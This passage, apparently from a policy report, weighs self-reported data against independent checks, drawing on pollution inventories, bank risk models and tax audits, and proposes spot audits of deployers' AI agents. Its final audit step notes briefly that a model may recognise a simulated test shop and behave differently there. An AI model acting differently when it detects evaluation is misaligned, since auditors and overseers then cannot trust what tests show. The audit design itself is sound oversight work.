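A monitor also picks up traffic and other factories, and the wind may carry a plant's emissions elsewhere, so a mismatch doesn't prove that any particular plant misreported. De Marchi and Hamilton therefore added a statistical test based on Benford's law, which describes the first digits in many sets of numbers that range from very small to very large. The share of numbers that begin with the digit d is

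P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30% of the reported figures should begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. Figures that people invent or guess often don't follow this pattern. The figures for lead and nitric acid didn't follow it, and De Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not reporting these two heavily regulated chemicals accurately.

*Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) reached a more favourable result. It tested the total releases of 7,684 sites in areas hit by flooding disasters and found that their digits fit the law closely, which it took as a sign that errors and manipulation weren't widespread. Because it tested totals, it could have missed a problem confined to one chemical. Benford's law is also poor at detecting consistent understatement. If every plant halved its true figure, the digits would still fit, because multiplying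 all the numbers by the same amount doesn't change the pattern.

Many of the figures plants report are calculations. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe one method in which a plant subtracts the amount of a chemical in its products from the amount it bought. If a plant buys 1,000 tons of a solvent and its products contain 990 tons, it reports a release of 10 tons. But if its purchase records are off by up to 1% in either direction, the true release could be anywhere from zero to 20 tons, even though the engineer was honest and the records were good.

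Some errors made plants look worse than they were. A 1997 evaluation from NACWA, an association of US sewage utilities, found that companies had reported releasing acids that they had used up in treating wastewater, when they should have reported zero. The app developers who declared data that their apps didn't collect made a similar mistake.

Other plants file no reports at all. Brehm and Hamilton (1996), in *Noncompliance in Environmental Reporting*, studied a campaign in Minnesota to find companies that should have reported to the inventory but hadn't. The campaign found many, but they tended to be small polluters, so adding them barely changed the totals. This is reassuring for a pollution inventory but would be less so for AI agents, because a company's size is a poor guide to what its undeclared agent can do.

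### Chinese power plants and a satellite

A continuous emission monitoring system is a set of sensors in a plant's chimney that records pollution throughout the day. The plant still runs the equipment, so the readings are a form of self-report, but they leave much less to the owner's judgement than an annual estimate. In the United States, a large power plant whose monitor stops working generally has to fill the gap with figures that tend to overstate its emissions, so it can't save money by switching the monitor off when emissions are high. The National Academies call these systems very valuable but note that extending them to more pollutants has been slow.

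China required its coal power plants to meet tighter limits on sulphur dioxide by July 2014. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared readings from the monitors at plants in Shanghai and three provinces with satellite measurements of the gas. After the deadline, the concentrations that the monitors reported fell by 13.9%. The decline in the satellite measurements was, on average, about half as large.

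The gap can be explained without false reporting, because a satellite measures all the sulphur dioxide in the air over an area, including gas from steelworks and household stoves. If power plants produced half of it and everything else stayed the same, a true fall of 13.9% in their emissions would reduce the satellite reading by about 7%.

But Karplus and colleagues found that the correspondence was weaker in areas where the limits had tightened most, which is where plants had the most to gain from a false reading. One would expect this pattern if some plants had tampered, but it isn't proof, because other sources might have grown faster there. Even so, the satellite data confirmed that air pollution had fallen, and many paper declarations lack even that much confirmation.

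### Methane measured from the air

Independent measurements of methane differ far more from official figures. In *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements*, Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues (2024) combined 15 aerial surveys of six regions that produced 52% of the country's onshore oil and 29% of its gas. They estimated that 2.95% of the gas produced there escaped into the air, roughly three times the rate in the government's national inventory. Regional rates ranged from 0.75% to 9.63%.

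The government's inventory isn't just a sum of operators' reports, and it covers areas that the aircraft didn't. The gap also doesn't show that operators lied, because an operator could have followed the reporting rules perfectly and still reported far too little. Many of the official figures come from counting pieces of equipment and multiplying by an average leak rate. This method misses rare, very large leaks, and in 11 of the 15 surveys, fewer than 2% of well sites produced most of the emissions from wells.

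A deployer could make the same kind of error with an AI agent. If the retailer estimates its losses from the typical mistaken refund, it will leave out the one afternoon when the agent refunds 4,000 customers twice.

The United States may soon collect much less of this information. About 8,200 large emitters must report to its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program each year (Chemnick, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*, 2026). In September 2025, EPA proposed to end this requirement permanently for 46 source categories (EPA, *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025*, 2026). Jones (*EPA Regulatory Plan Signals Emissions Shift*, 2026) counts 47 categories in total and adds that oil and gas systems would not have to report until 2034. EPA hadn't finalised the proposal by mid-October 2026.

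EPA moved the deadline for the 2025 reports from March to October 2026, and then to 10 March 2027 (EPA, 2026). Some states are expanding their own programmes in the meantime, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*.

Companies don't necessarily want reporting to disappear. In *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data*, an article for the campaigning news site DeSmog, Santarsiero (2026) reports that the oil and gas industry tried to weaken the methane rules while keeping the federal reporting system it relies on. One incentive to understate emissions has weakened for now. Congress had planned to charge operators for excess methane based on their reports, but it has postponed the charge until 2034, and EPA lists the rule that implemented it as no longer in effect.

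### Responsible Care

After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the chemical industry tried to show that it could regulate itself. Its main US trade association introduced Responsible Care, which committed members to environmental and safety codes. Members reported their own progress, and at first the programme required no outside verification and had no explicit sanctions for members that ignored the codes.

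King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the Toxics Release Inventory to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They adjusted for the size and type of each plant and weighted chemicals by toxicity. Companies that polluted more than others in their part of the industry were more likely to join. After the programme started, members improved no faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested that members improved more slowly.

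The programme attracted worse performers, much as Edelman found with TRUSTe's seal for websites. A raw comparison would therefore have been unfair to the programme, so King and Lenox looked at the rate of improvement. Their measure of pollution relied on the releases that plants themselves reported to the inventory, so if members became more thorough about reporting, they would have seemed to improve more slowly than they really did.

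Even so, the study offers little support for unenforced codes. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later compared members' plants with statistically similar plants and estimated that membership had raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The trade association has since required outside certification of members' management systems, so neither result necessarily describes the programme today.

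### Where self-reporting has worked

Wastewater reports have a better record than estimates of toxic releases. Laplante and Rilstone (1996) studied pulp and paper mills in Quebec, Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied them in the United States, and neither study found signs of systematic misreporting. Mills regularly reported breaking their own permits, which they would have been unlikely to do if falsifying the reports had been easy and safe. GAO was less confident, concluding in 1993 that EPA couldn't ensure that such data were accurate because there were too few checks. It did not conclude that the data were wrong.

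Telle (2013), in *Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Regulations*, studied some inspections that Norway's environmental regulator had assigned at random. Inspectors found violations that did not appear in firms' own reports. Because the regulator chose these firms at random, the result can't have come from targeting firms it already suspected. The firms may have hidden the violations or failed to notice them, but in either case a regulator that relied on the reports alone would have missed them.

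Reporting can also change behaviour without a limit attached. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts between 1990 and 2003. Partway through this period, a federal rule required larger suppliers to mail every customer an annual report on water quality. The rule reduced these suppliers' violations of drinking water standards by an estimated 30% to 44%, and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Suppliers test their own water, so changes in testing might account for part of the fall, though it is hard to see why a supplier would start cheating on the tests only when it had to mail out the results.

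Yang, Muller and Liang (2021) found a smaller effect in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*. They compared US power plants that had to report under the greenhouse gas programme with plants that didn't, before and after it began in 2010. Reporting reduced the covered plants' carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity by about 7%. Only plants that emitted more than 25,000 tonnes a year had to report, and some of the reduction came from companies with plants on both sides of the threshold shifting emissions to those below it. A company with several AI agents could similarly move risky tasks to an agent below the reporting threshold.

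### Why some reports are more accurate

The wastewater reports probably look better partly because they are based on samples. An inspector can take another sample from the same pipe and compare the results, whereas repeating a calculation of methane leaks would only reproduce its assumptions. The number of refunds an AI agent issued last month is like a wastewater sample, because it can be checked against the payment system's own count. A score for the agent's "blast radius" is closer to an estimated leak rate.

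The Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act both allow up to two years in prison for knowingly making a false statement in a required document, so criminal law alone can't explain the difference. A prosecutor has to prove that the person knew the statement was false, which is much easier when a laboratory sheet shows one number and the report shows another than when an engineer picked the lower of two published leak rates. The threat of prison therefore works best for facts that somebody has measured. Regulators can also encourage honest reports by reducing the penalty for violations that firms disclose.

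The chance of a visit matters too, and its effect extends beyond the plant visited. Shimshack and Ward estimated that one additional fine against a mill cut violations statewide by about two-thirds the following year, and nearly all of this effect came from the regulator's stronger reputation among mills. Visits achieve less when plants choose and pay the auditor, as they did in Gujarat, India, or when they can pollute less on days when they know a monitor is running.

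Lead reporting in the United States improved for some reason other than stronger deterrence. In 2001, EPA introduced a stricter rule that greatly lowered the threshold for reporting lead. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014) applied tests based on Benford's law to reports from before and after the change and found that the later reports were significantly more accurate. Yet the probability of an audit and the expected penalty for misreporting had both apparently fallen, while plants had more to do to reduce their emissions. If plants had simply weighed gains against penalties, their reports should have become less accurate.

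Zahran and colleagues suggest that the rule's specific requirements led companies to invest in better ways of handling the information, and that growing public concern about lead may have helped. If they are right, some of the earlier errors came from plants that had never tracked their lead carefully, and requiring them to do so was enough to correct many of those errors.

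## Banks' risk estimates and tax returns

Large banks report how risky their own loans are, and a formula uses those estimates to set how much capital each bank must hold, at its own expense, as a safeguard against losses. Pollution reports, by contrast, give regulators and neighbours information they can react to. Banking is therefore a close precedent for rules that would set an AI agent's controls from its deployer's answers.

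### How an estimate sets a bank's capital

A bank funds its loans partly with borrowed money, such as deposits, and partly with its owners' money, called capital. When borrowers fail to repay, the owners' money absorbs the losses first. The Basel rules, which an international committee of supervisors writes, therefore require more capital for riskier loans:

required capital = 8% × risk weight × size of loan

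Under the standardised approach, the rules set the risk weight. A company without a credit rating typically has a weight of 100%, so an unsecured loan of €100 million requires €8 million of capital. Since 2007, large banks have also been able to use their own models, which estimate the probability that a borrower will default within a year. A formula converts this probability into a risk weight. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) gives figures for a typical corporate loan.

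| Estimated probability of default | Risk weight | Capital for an unsecured loan of €100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 65% | €5.19 million |
| 0.49% | 73% | €5.85 million |
| 0.54% | 76% | €6.09 million |

If a bank believes the true probability of default is 0.54% but reports 0.38%, it needs €0.9 million less capital for €100 million of loans. With €6.09 million of capital, it could support €117 million of such loans instead of €100 million.

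The argument for using banks' models resembles the argument for starting with a deployer's description. Fixed risk weights treat a safe company and a risky one alike, which encourages banks to lend to the risky one at a higher interest rate. Banks also have information about their borrowers that fixed weights leave out. Before a bank could use a model to set its capital requirement, it had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years and get the supervisor's approval. Few proposals for AI agents include this much checking in advance.

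### One borrower at two German banks

Behn and colleagues studied German loans of at least €1.5 million between 2008 and 2012. Of 1,603 banks, 45 used their own risk models to set their capital. Supervisors approved these models at different times, so each bank moved its loans to this system in stages. During the transition, it estimated default probabilities for all these loans but used the estimates to set its capital for only some of them.

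A company that borrowed from two of these banks might have one loan of each kind. Both banks were estimating the same probability of default, because it depends on the company and not on the terms of the loan. For the same company in the same year, estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they determined the bank's capital.

The full set of loans shows a similar pattern.

| | Estimate sets capital | Estimate doesn't yet set capital |
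|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks estimated default rates well when the estimates did not affect their capital requirements. Those estimates closely matched the default rate in 2008 and were slightly too high afterwards. The models used to set capital gave estimates that were too low overall, but they were slightly better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default. A regulator could therefore learn something from how a bank ranked its borrowers by risk, even if it distrusted the estimates themselves. A deployer's ranking of its own agents might be useful in the same way.

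Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, an increase of 76%, if the formula had used actual default rates. Most of this shortfall came from the quarter of loans that the banks rated safest. The banks estimated an average default rate of 0.06% for these loans, but 0.53% of the borrowers defaulted. Some of this gap would appear even if banks estimated honestly, because sorting loans by their estimates puts many accidental underestimates in the lowest group. But the same sorting should put many accidental overestimates in the highest group, which would push defaults there below the estimates. Defaults in that group were instead 1.2 times the estimates.

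### Did the German banks know?

The best evidence that banks understated risk is the interest rates they charged. Banks charged more for loans whose risk estimates set their capital requirements, even when lending to the same company in the same year, which would be odd if they believed those loans were safer. However, Behn and colleagues had to infer the rates from companies' accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

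Banks also understated risk more when they had more to gain from it. They gave lower estimates for the same company when they had less capital to spare, or when lending provided more of their income. Estimates fell further short of actual defaults for loans issued in the year after the new rules began than for loans issued the year before. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009. There was no such difference among loans whose estimates didn't affect how much capital the bank had to hold.

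Yet estimates for existing borrowers did not fall when their loans moved to the new system. Supervisors would have noticed a sudden drop. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may instead have ignored unfavourable "soft" information, such as doubts about a company's managers, when they assessed new loans. Banks can do this without falsifying a number, and an outsider would struggle to prove it.

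The estimates on record could be too low even if every bank reported honestly. When several banks assess a company, the most optimistic one may offer the best terms and win the loan. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out, but a bank that won business through honest optimism would have little reason to charge higher interest.

Supervisors missed the problem partly because they examined the models one at a time and couldn't see the interest rates on individual loans. Regulators of AI agents could ask for the figures a deployer uses in its own business. If the retailer reports that its refund agent rarely makes mistakes but has set aside $400,000 to cover them, the budget is probably a better estimate than the report.

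### Fifteen banks rating the same loans

Large loans often come from a group of banks, each of which separately estimates the borrower's risk. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the estimates of 15 banks in a US programme that covers shared loans of at least $20 million. Their data included 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. For each loan, they measured how far a bank's estimate was from the median estimate of the banks reporting on it.

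On average, one bank's risk estimates were 0.32 percentage points below the median and another's were 0.47 points above it. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates. When Plosser and Santos combined each bank's loans into a portfolio, the gap between weakly and strongly capitalised banks reached about one percentage point, which is large compared with the median estimate of 0.7% for a typical loan.

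This method works even when nobody knows the true risk. It can show whether banks' errors tend to favor them, but not which bank was right. Plosser and Santos argue that an incompetent bank would make inaccurate estimates, but not consistently low ones. A bank with little capital might be more relaxed about risk, so they also followed each bank over time and found that the same bank gave lower estimates, relative to the others, when its capital ratio was lower.

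The effect was stronger for private companies, where outsiders know less and banks have more discretion. Weakly capitalised banks' reported estimates also explained less of the variation in loan interest rates. These banks seem to have set rates using information that they left out of their reports. The version published in 2018, *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, reaches the same main conclusions.

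Whether banks understate risk more for safe or risky borrowers is weak evidence of motive, because researchers have used the same capital formula to predict both patterns. The formula is steepest for safe borrowers, so a small cut in a low estimate saves a lot of capital. Behn and colleagues therefore expected banks to understate risk most for safe borrowers. Plosser and Santos expected the opposite, reasoning that banks need a bigger cut to save the same capital on a risky loan. Both teams found what they expected. Units may explain part of the disagreement, because cutting every estimate by 20% takes 0.02 percentage points off an estimate of 0.1% but 0.6 points off an estimate of 3%.

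A regulator could use the same method on AI agents. If 40 shops deploy the same vendor's agent with the same tools, the shops should give similar answers about whether it can reverse a payment or remember past conversations. A shop whose answers are always more favourable than the median would be worth visiting. The comparison wouldn't work for facts that differ between shops, such as how carefully clerks review refunds. Plosser and Santos also warn that banks may respond to comparisons by reporting what they expect other banks to report.

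### Losses on the trading desk

Banks also estimate the risk of the shares, bonds and currencies they trade. Their main measure is "value at risk", a loss that they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100. These estimates are unusually easy to check, because each day's result shows whether the bank lost more than that amount.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected quarterly figures from 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. If a bank's risk estimates are accurate, its losses should exceed them on 1% of trading days, which is an average of 0.63 times in a quarter of about 63 trading days.

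| Period | Average breaches per quarter |
|---|---|
| Expected from accurate estimates | 0.63 |
| 2002 to 2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007 to 2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010 to 2013 | 0.15 |
| Whole period | 0.54 |

Over the whole period, the banks' estimates look accurate, and in calm years they were very cautious. But a bank whose equity (its owners' funds as a share of its assets) was one standard deviation lower had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter. Begley and colleagues estimate that this corresponds to understating risk by about 20%. The effect was larger when the whole financial system was under stress, when supervisors most needed accurate figures.

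A bank with less equity may take more or fewer risks, but that shouldn't affect the number of breaches if it adjusts its estimate accordingly. Begley and colleagues also compared each bank with its own average and allowed for events that affected all banks in a quarter. Even so, the financial crisis could still have both reduced some banks' equity and caused larger losses than their models predicted.

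Begley and colleagues used a penalty threshold to separate bad models from strategic underreporting. A bank with five or more breaches in a year faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. A bank that has already had four in the past three quarters can expect to reach five anyway, so it has less reason to be careful. These banks averaged 2.38 breaches in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with fewer past breaches. Their models were probably also worse, but the difference remained when the researchers looked only at banks near the threshold. The test has only 24 observations above the threshold, so it supports the main result but doesn't settle the question.

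The penalty was weak. A bank had to hold at least three times its reported ten-day value at risk, and breaches could raise the multiplier to four at most. Suppose a bank's true figure is $100 million. If it reports honestly, it must hold $300 million, but if it reports $80 million, it needs only $240 million. If its daily results follow a normal distribution, it will have about eight breaches a year instead of two or three, and its multiplier will rise. It will still hold less than an honest bank until the multiplier reaches 3.75, and even at four only $320 million.

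Supervisors could also demand more information or, in extreme cases, suspend the model. But the multiplier mostly restored the missing capital from then on and didn't charge the bank for the time it had spent with too little. A bank that is short of capital now and expects to raise it more cheaply next year benefits from that delay. Similarly, a struggling company that deploys an AI agent might accept a larger penalty later to spend less on controls today.

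### The output floor

*Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026) describes how supervisors came to distrust the differences between banks' models. In one exercise, 32 large banks assessed the same hypothetical loans, and their answers differed enough to move some banks' capital ratios by two percentage points from a benchmark of 10%. The European Central Bank then spent five years reviewing models and made more than 5,000 findings. Its review raised risk-weighted assets, the sum of banks' loans after each is multiplied by its risk weight, by about €275 billion, or about 12% for the models reviewed. Substantial differences between banks remained.

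The Basel committee's answer, agreed in 2017, was an output floor. A bank may still use its own models, but its risk-weighted assets can't be lower than 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of (own calculation) and (72.5% × standardised calculation)

In the Basel Committee's example, a bank's own calculation gives 76 and the standardised one gives 140. The floor is 101.5, so the bank must use that figure. At a capital requirement of 8%, it needs 8.12 of capital instead of 6.08. Without its own models it would need 11.2, so it keeps some of the benefit of using them.

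Governments have adopted the floor at different speeds. The table draws on Arnal and Lannoo for the EU and the United States, and on KPMG for the United Kingdom.

| Jurisdiction | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU | The floor is 55% this year and rises to 72.5% from 2030, with some temporary exceptions until at least 2032 |
| United Kingdom | Regulators published final rules in January; they start in January 2027, with the full floor from January 2030 |
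| United States | Regulators proposed in March to remove most internal models, without a general 72.5% floor |

The European Commission has asked whether it should change the floor, and the banking industry wants it weakened. Eurofi (2026) warns that differences between jurisdictions will grow unless governments make a new effort to close them.

Current US rules are stricter in one respect. According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen, the largest US banks must calculate their capital both ways and use the more demanding result, which is in effect a floor of 100%. Arnal and Lannoo argue that the March proposal is no precedent for weakening the EU's floor, because banks that can't use their own models don't need a limit on them. Their argument is convincing for loans but less so for trading, where the proposal keeps internal models. Bloomberg Law's *US Twist on Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity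 Demands in EU* (2026) reports that the floor would not apply to banks' markets businesses, where Begley and colleagues found understatement.

A floor also has a drawback. The bank in the example gains nothing by reducing its own calculation from 76 to 60, whether by lying or by making safer loans. It could take on more risk without needing more capital until its own calculation passed 101.5, as long as the standardised figure stayed the same.

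### A floor under an agent's controls

Rules for AI agents could require a minimum set of safeguards however deployers describe their agents. For example, any agent whose account can send money might need a spending cap, a tamper-evident log and an off switch, whatever its deployer says about its autonomy. The deployer's answers would then determine only which additional controls apply.

This would reduce the reward for lying as well as the harm. In the earlier example, the retailer's controls cost $200,000 a year in the high tier and $20,000 in the low tier, so understating saved $180,000. If the minimum safeguards cost $60,000, understating would save $140,000. With a 2% chance of being caught, the loss needed to deter the retailer would fall from $9 million to $7 million. If the minimum were 72.5% of the high-tier cost, the percentage used in banking, it would cost $145,000 and the loss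 needed would fall to $2.75 million.

But a minimum that expensive would be unfair to a shop whose agent really is low-risk and needs only $20,000 of controls. Banking partly avoids this problem because the standardised approach varies with facts that are fairly easy to check, such as the type of borrower or the size of a mortgage relative to the house's value. A floor for agents could vary with the permissions on their accounts. An agent that can only read the returns policy would then need very few controls, and one that can pay customers would need more.

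Some researchers would rely less on risk estimates. In a review article, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) point to the advantages of simpler measures such as a leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets regardless of how risky the bank says they are. They also doubt that models written by supervisors would solve the problem, because banks would change their behaviour to suit those models too.

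### Random tax audits in Denmark

A floor limits how much a bank can save by giving a false answer. Tax authorities often make false answers pointless by getting the same information from someone else. Employers report their staff's wages and banks report their customers' interest, so the authority can compare these reports with each person's return.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, tested how this affects evasion in a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

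The 2010 working paper *Unwilling or unable to cheat* found that people evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that a third party had reported, and on 37% of the income that only they reported. Third parties reported 95% of all income, which implies that people hid only about 2% of their income overall. A country's tax returns can therefore be very accurate even if its taxpayers are not unusually honest.

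People who had been audited declared substantially more self-reported income the next year. Kleven and colleagues attribute the increase to taxpayers' higher estimate of their chance of being caught. The letters also increased declared income, and the effect was larger when the stated probability of an audit was higher.

The randomisation makes these two results strong evidence about audits and threats. The gap between 0.3% and 37% is weaker evidence, because people were not randomly assigned to have an employer. Self-employed people may differ from employees in their willingness to take risks, and their income is harder to calculate, so some of the gap could reflect character or honest mistakes. But a difference of more than a hundredfold is hard to explain by these factors alone.

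The experiment also partly supports self-reporting. Danes declared about 63% of the income that nobody else had reported. A tax authority that ignored their returns would lose most of that information.

### The US tax gap

Estimates from the IRS, the US tax authority, show a similar pattern for 2014 to 2016. Withholding means the payer deducts the tax before the person receives the money.

| How much of the income others report | Share misreported |
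|---|---|
| Substantial reporting, with withholding | 1% |
| Substantial reporting, without withholding | 6% |
| Little or no reporting | 55% |

At these average rates, an employee who earned $100,000 would declare $99,000, while a self-employed builder with the same income would declare $45,000. These figures include mistakes as well as fraud. Like the Danish figures, they also compare different kinds of people and income.

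The IRS published its tax gap projections for 2022 in October 2024. CRFB's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022* attributes $381 billion to individuals who underreported their income tax. Of this, $179 billion (47%) came from income with little or no outside reporting, including $117 billion from people who run their own businesses outside farming. The IRS still projected that it would eventually collect 86.9% of the tax owed for that year.

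The 6% and 1% rows suggest that a second report accounts for most of the reduction in misreporting and that withholding adds a little more. Withholding is closer to a technical control than to a report, because the employee never receives the money and so can't spend it. A payment company that refused to process refunds above the retailer's declared cap would have a similar effect. The retailer could still declare a false cap, but its agent couldn't exceed the declared amount.

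### Facts that nobody else can report

Banks understated risk and taxpayers understated income most when they had room to do so and something to gain. German banks' estimates were accurate when they didn't affect the banks' capital requirements, and taxpayers reported their wages almost perfectly when their employer had already reported them. The same bank or taxpayer could therefore be more reliable on some questions than on others.

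Often no outside party can confirm what a deployer reports about its agent the way an employer can confirm the wages on a tax return. The payment company could confirm the refund agent's total refunds, and the company that supplies the language model has its own logs, but neither knows how carefully the retailer's clerks review requests.

Outsiders have even fewer records of some agents. An agent that ranks job applicants may read files on the employer's server and write its scores to a spreadsheet. It makes no payments, and the applicants may never learn that it exists. If the employer also runs the model on its own computers, the employer may be the only source for every answer on the form.

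A second reporter also has to be independent. An employer has its own reason to report wages in full, because they reduce its taxable profit. An agent's vendor, like a shop's bank in card security, may prefer not to contradict a customer. A payment company can report more independently if it has to report the same types of totals for every client and the regulator can check them against the company's accounts.

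A regulator could therefore mark each question on its form according to who besides the retailer knows the answer. It could fill in the refund total from the payment company's report and reserve its inspectors for questions only the retailer can answer, such as how clerks review refunds.

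## Spot audits and outside auditors

A regulator with few inspectors can check only a small share of deployers' forms, but a deployer that thinks it might be audited still has a reason to answer honestly. The strength of that reason depends on how many audits the regulator does and how it chooses whom to audit.

### Fifty audits for 1,000 forms

Suppose 1,000 companies deploy AI agents. On their forms, 900 declare a low risk and 100 declare a high risk. The regulator can afford 50 spot audits a year, and it might be tempted to spend them all on the 100 high-risk companies, whose agents can do the most harm.

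Those audits would show whether high-risk deployers had the controls they claimed, but they wouldn't catch any deployer that had wrongly placed its agent in the low tier, because all of those deployers are among the other 900. The policy would also put honest deployers at a disadvantage, because a deployer could avoid both the controls and the inspections by understating its agent's risk.

If the regulator instead picks 50 of the 900 low declarers at random, each has a 5.6% chance of an audit. Understating saved the retailer in the earlier example $180,000 a year, so the loss from being caught must exceed $3.24 million to deter it at these odds. If auditors recognise only half of the false claims they examine, the loss must exceed $6.48 million.

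The regulator can improve the odds by using information that deployers don't control. Suppose payment companies report that 200 of the 900 supposedly low-risk agents can send money. The regulator could use 40 of its 50 audits on those 200 and spread the other 10 over the remaining 700.

| Use of the audits | Chance that an audit exposes an understatement | Loss needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 on high-risk declarers | 0% | No loss is large enough |
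| 50 at random among 900 low declarers | 5.6% | $3.24 million |
| The same, but auditors miss half of false claims | 2.8% | $6.48 million |
| 40 among the 200 agents that can send money | 20% | $900,000 |
| 10 among the other 700 | 1.4% | $12.6 million |

Some audits should stay random, no matter how good the targeting is. If deployers learn that inspectors never visit a certain kind of agent, those who run that kind can make false claims on their forms without fear of inspection. Random audits also measure how common false forms are, which can't be learned from fraud settlements, however many there are.

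Fifty audits give only a rough estimate of how many forms are false. If five of the 50 are false, the best estimate for all 900 is 10%, but the true share could plausibly be between about 3% and 22%. If all 50 are accurate, up to about 6% of the 900, or roughly 50 agents, could still have false forms. The sample also leaves out companies that never filed a form, so the regulator would need another list, such as the payment companies' customers, to find them.

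### Closer checks on past offenders

In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why many US plants seemed to obey pollution rules although inspectors rarely came and fines were small. In his model, the regulator sorts firms into two groups. Firms in the ordinary group face few inspections. A firm caught breaking the rules moves to a watched group, where inspections are more frequent and penalties higher, and it can return only by passing inspections. A watched firm therefore has reason to comply both to avoid the higher penalties and to get back to the ordinary group.

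Suppose the regulator has caught 40 deployers understating and now gives each a 50% chance of an audit each year. A loss of just over $360,000 is then enough to deter them from understating again. But these deployers use up 20 of the 50 audits, which leaves 30 for the other 860 low declarers. Their chance of an audit falls to 3.5%, and the loss needed to deter them rises to $5.16 million. The prospect of joining the watch list offsets some of this lost deterrence, though probably not all.

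In Harrington's model, some firms break the rules until an inspector catches them and behave well only while on the watch list. That may be tolerable for an agent that issues small refunds, but it is a poor way to regulate one that could empty customers' accounts in its first month. The method also depends on recognising past offenders, and a deployer might avoid the list by running its agent through a new company.

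### What inspections have achieved

Extra inspections sometimes do little. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment, run with an Indian environmental regulator, that doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random, and compliance rose only slightly.

Duflo and colleagues blame poor targeting. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year and might inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. They estimate, using a statistical model based on the experiment, that visits chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. That ratio comes from a simulation, so it is less certain than the experimental result.

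A regulator of AI agents couldn't copy this approach at first, because it would have no record of which deployers usually cause trouble. It would build one through random audits. Even the experienced Indian regulator had poor information about plants' pollution, and the study concludes that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that safety inspectors had picked at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. The inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs, as Levine (2012) told Congress. The study found no sign that inspections harmed sales, wages or employment.

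Part of the explanation may be that a safety inspector can point out an unguarded machine and the owner can fix it. An agent audit could help in the same way. If the retailer learned that its refund agent could change suppliers' bank details, it would probably remove that permission without any threat. However, the Californian study measured workplaces that inspectors visited, so it provides little evidence about deployers that inspectors don't visit, and the example of 50 audits relies mostly on those deployers.

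The timing of checks matters as well. Many US air monitors have measured particle pollution on only one day in six, on a public schedule. Using satellite data, Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found that the air was significantly worse on the other five days. The difference was largest when an area was at risk of breaking federal limits. Local governments also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, so they may have helped coordinate the improvement.

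If a regulator told the retailer a month in advance that it would audit the refund agent on 3 June, the regulator would learn only how carefully the retailer ran the agent that day.

### Auditing the refund agent

A spot audit of the retailer's agent could take five steps.

1. **Sample.** The regulator draws the retailer's name by lottery and gives no warning. It records the odds of each draw so that it can later estimate the error rate among all deployers.
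2. **Freeze.** The auditor copies the agent's instructions, tools, permissions, saved memory and model version, and collects the past three months of logs. The agent can keep working, but the audit concerns the copy.
3. **Compare.** The auditor checks each answer on the form against the agent's permissions, the payment records and the logs.
4. **Replay.** The auditor connects the copy to an imitation shop with no real money and gives it 200 past requests, each several times, because an agent may respond differently to the same message.
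5. **Reclassify.** The auditor completes a new form from the evidence alone and works out the tier.

The logs cover the months before the visit, so they protect the audit against a sudden improvement in behaviour. Freezing the agent is harder when another company runs the language model, because the retailer can hand over its own settings but not the model. If the provider has withdrawn the version the agent used before the replay, the auditor will be testing a different agent. Regulators could require providers to keep old versions available to auditors for, say, six months.

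The replay is the least reliable step, because a model may notice that the shop is fake. Replaying past requests lets the auditor compare the copy's behavior with what the agent did at the time. If the copy asks a clerk about every large refund and the original rarely did, the log is the better evidence. The auditor should also confirm that the imitation shop is offline, since Anthropic wrongly believed its own test environment was.

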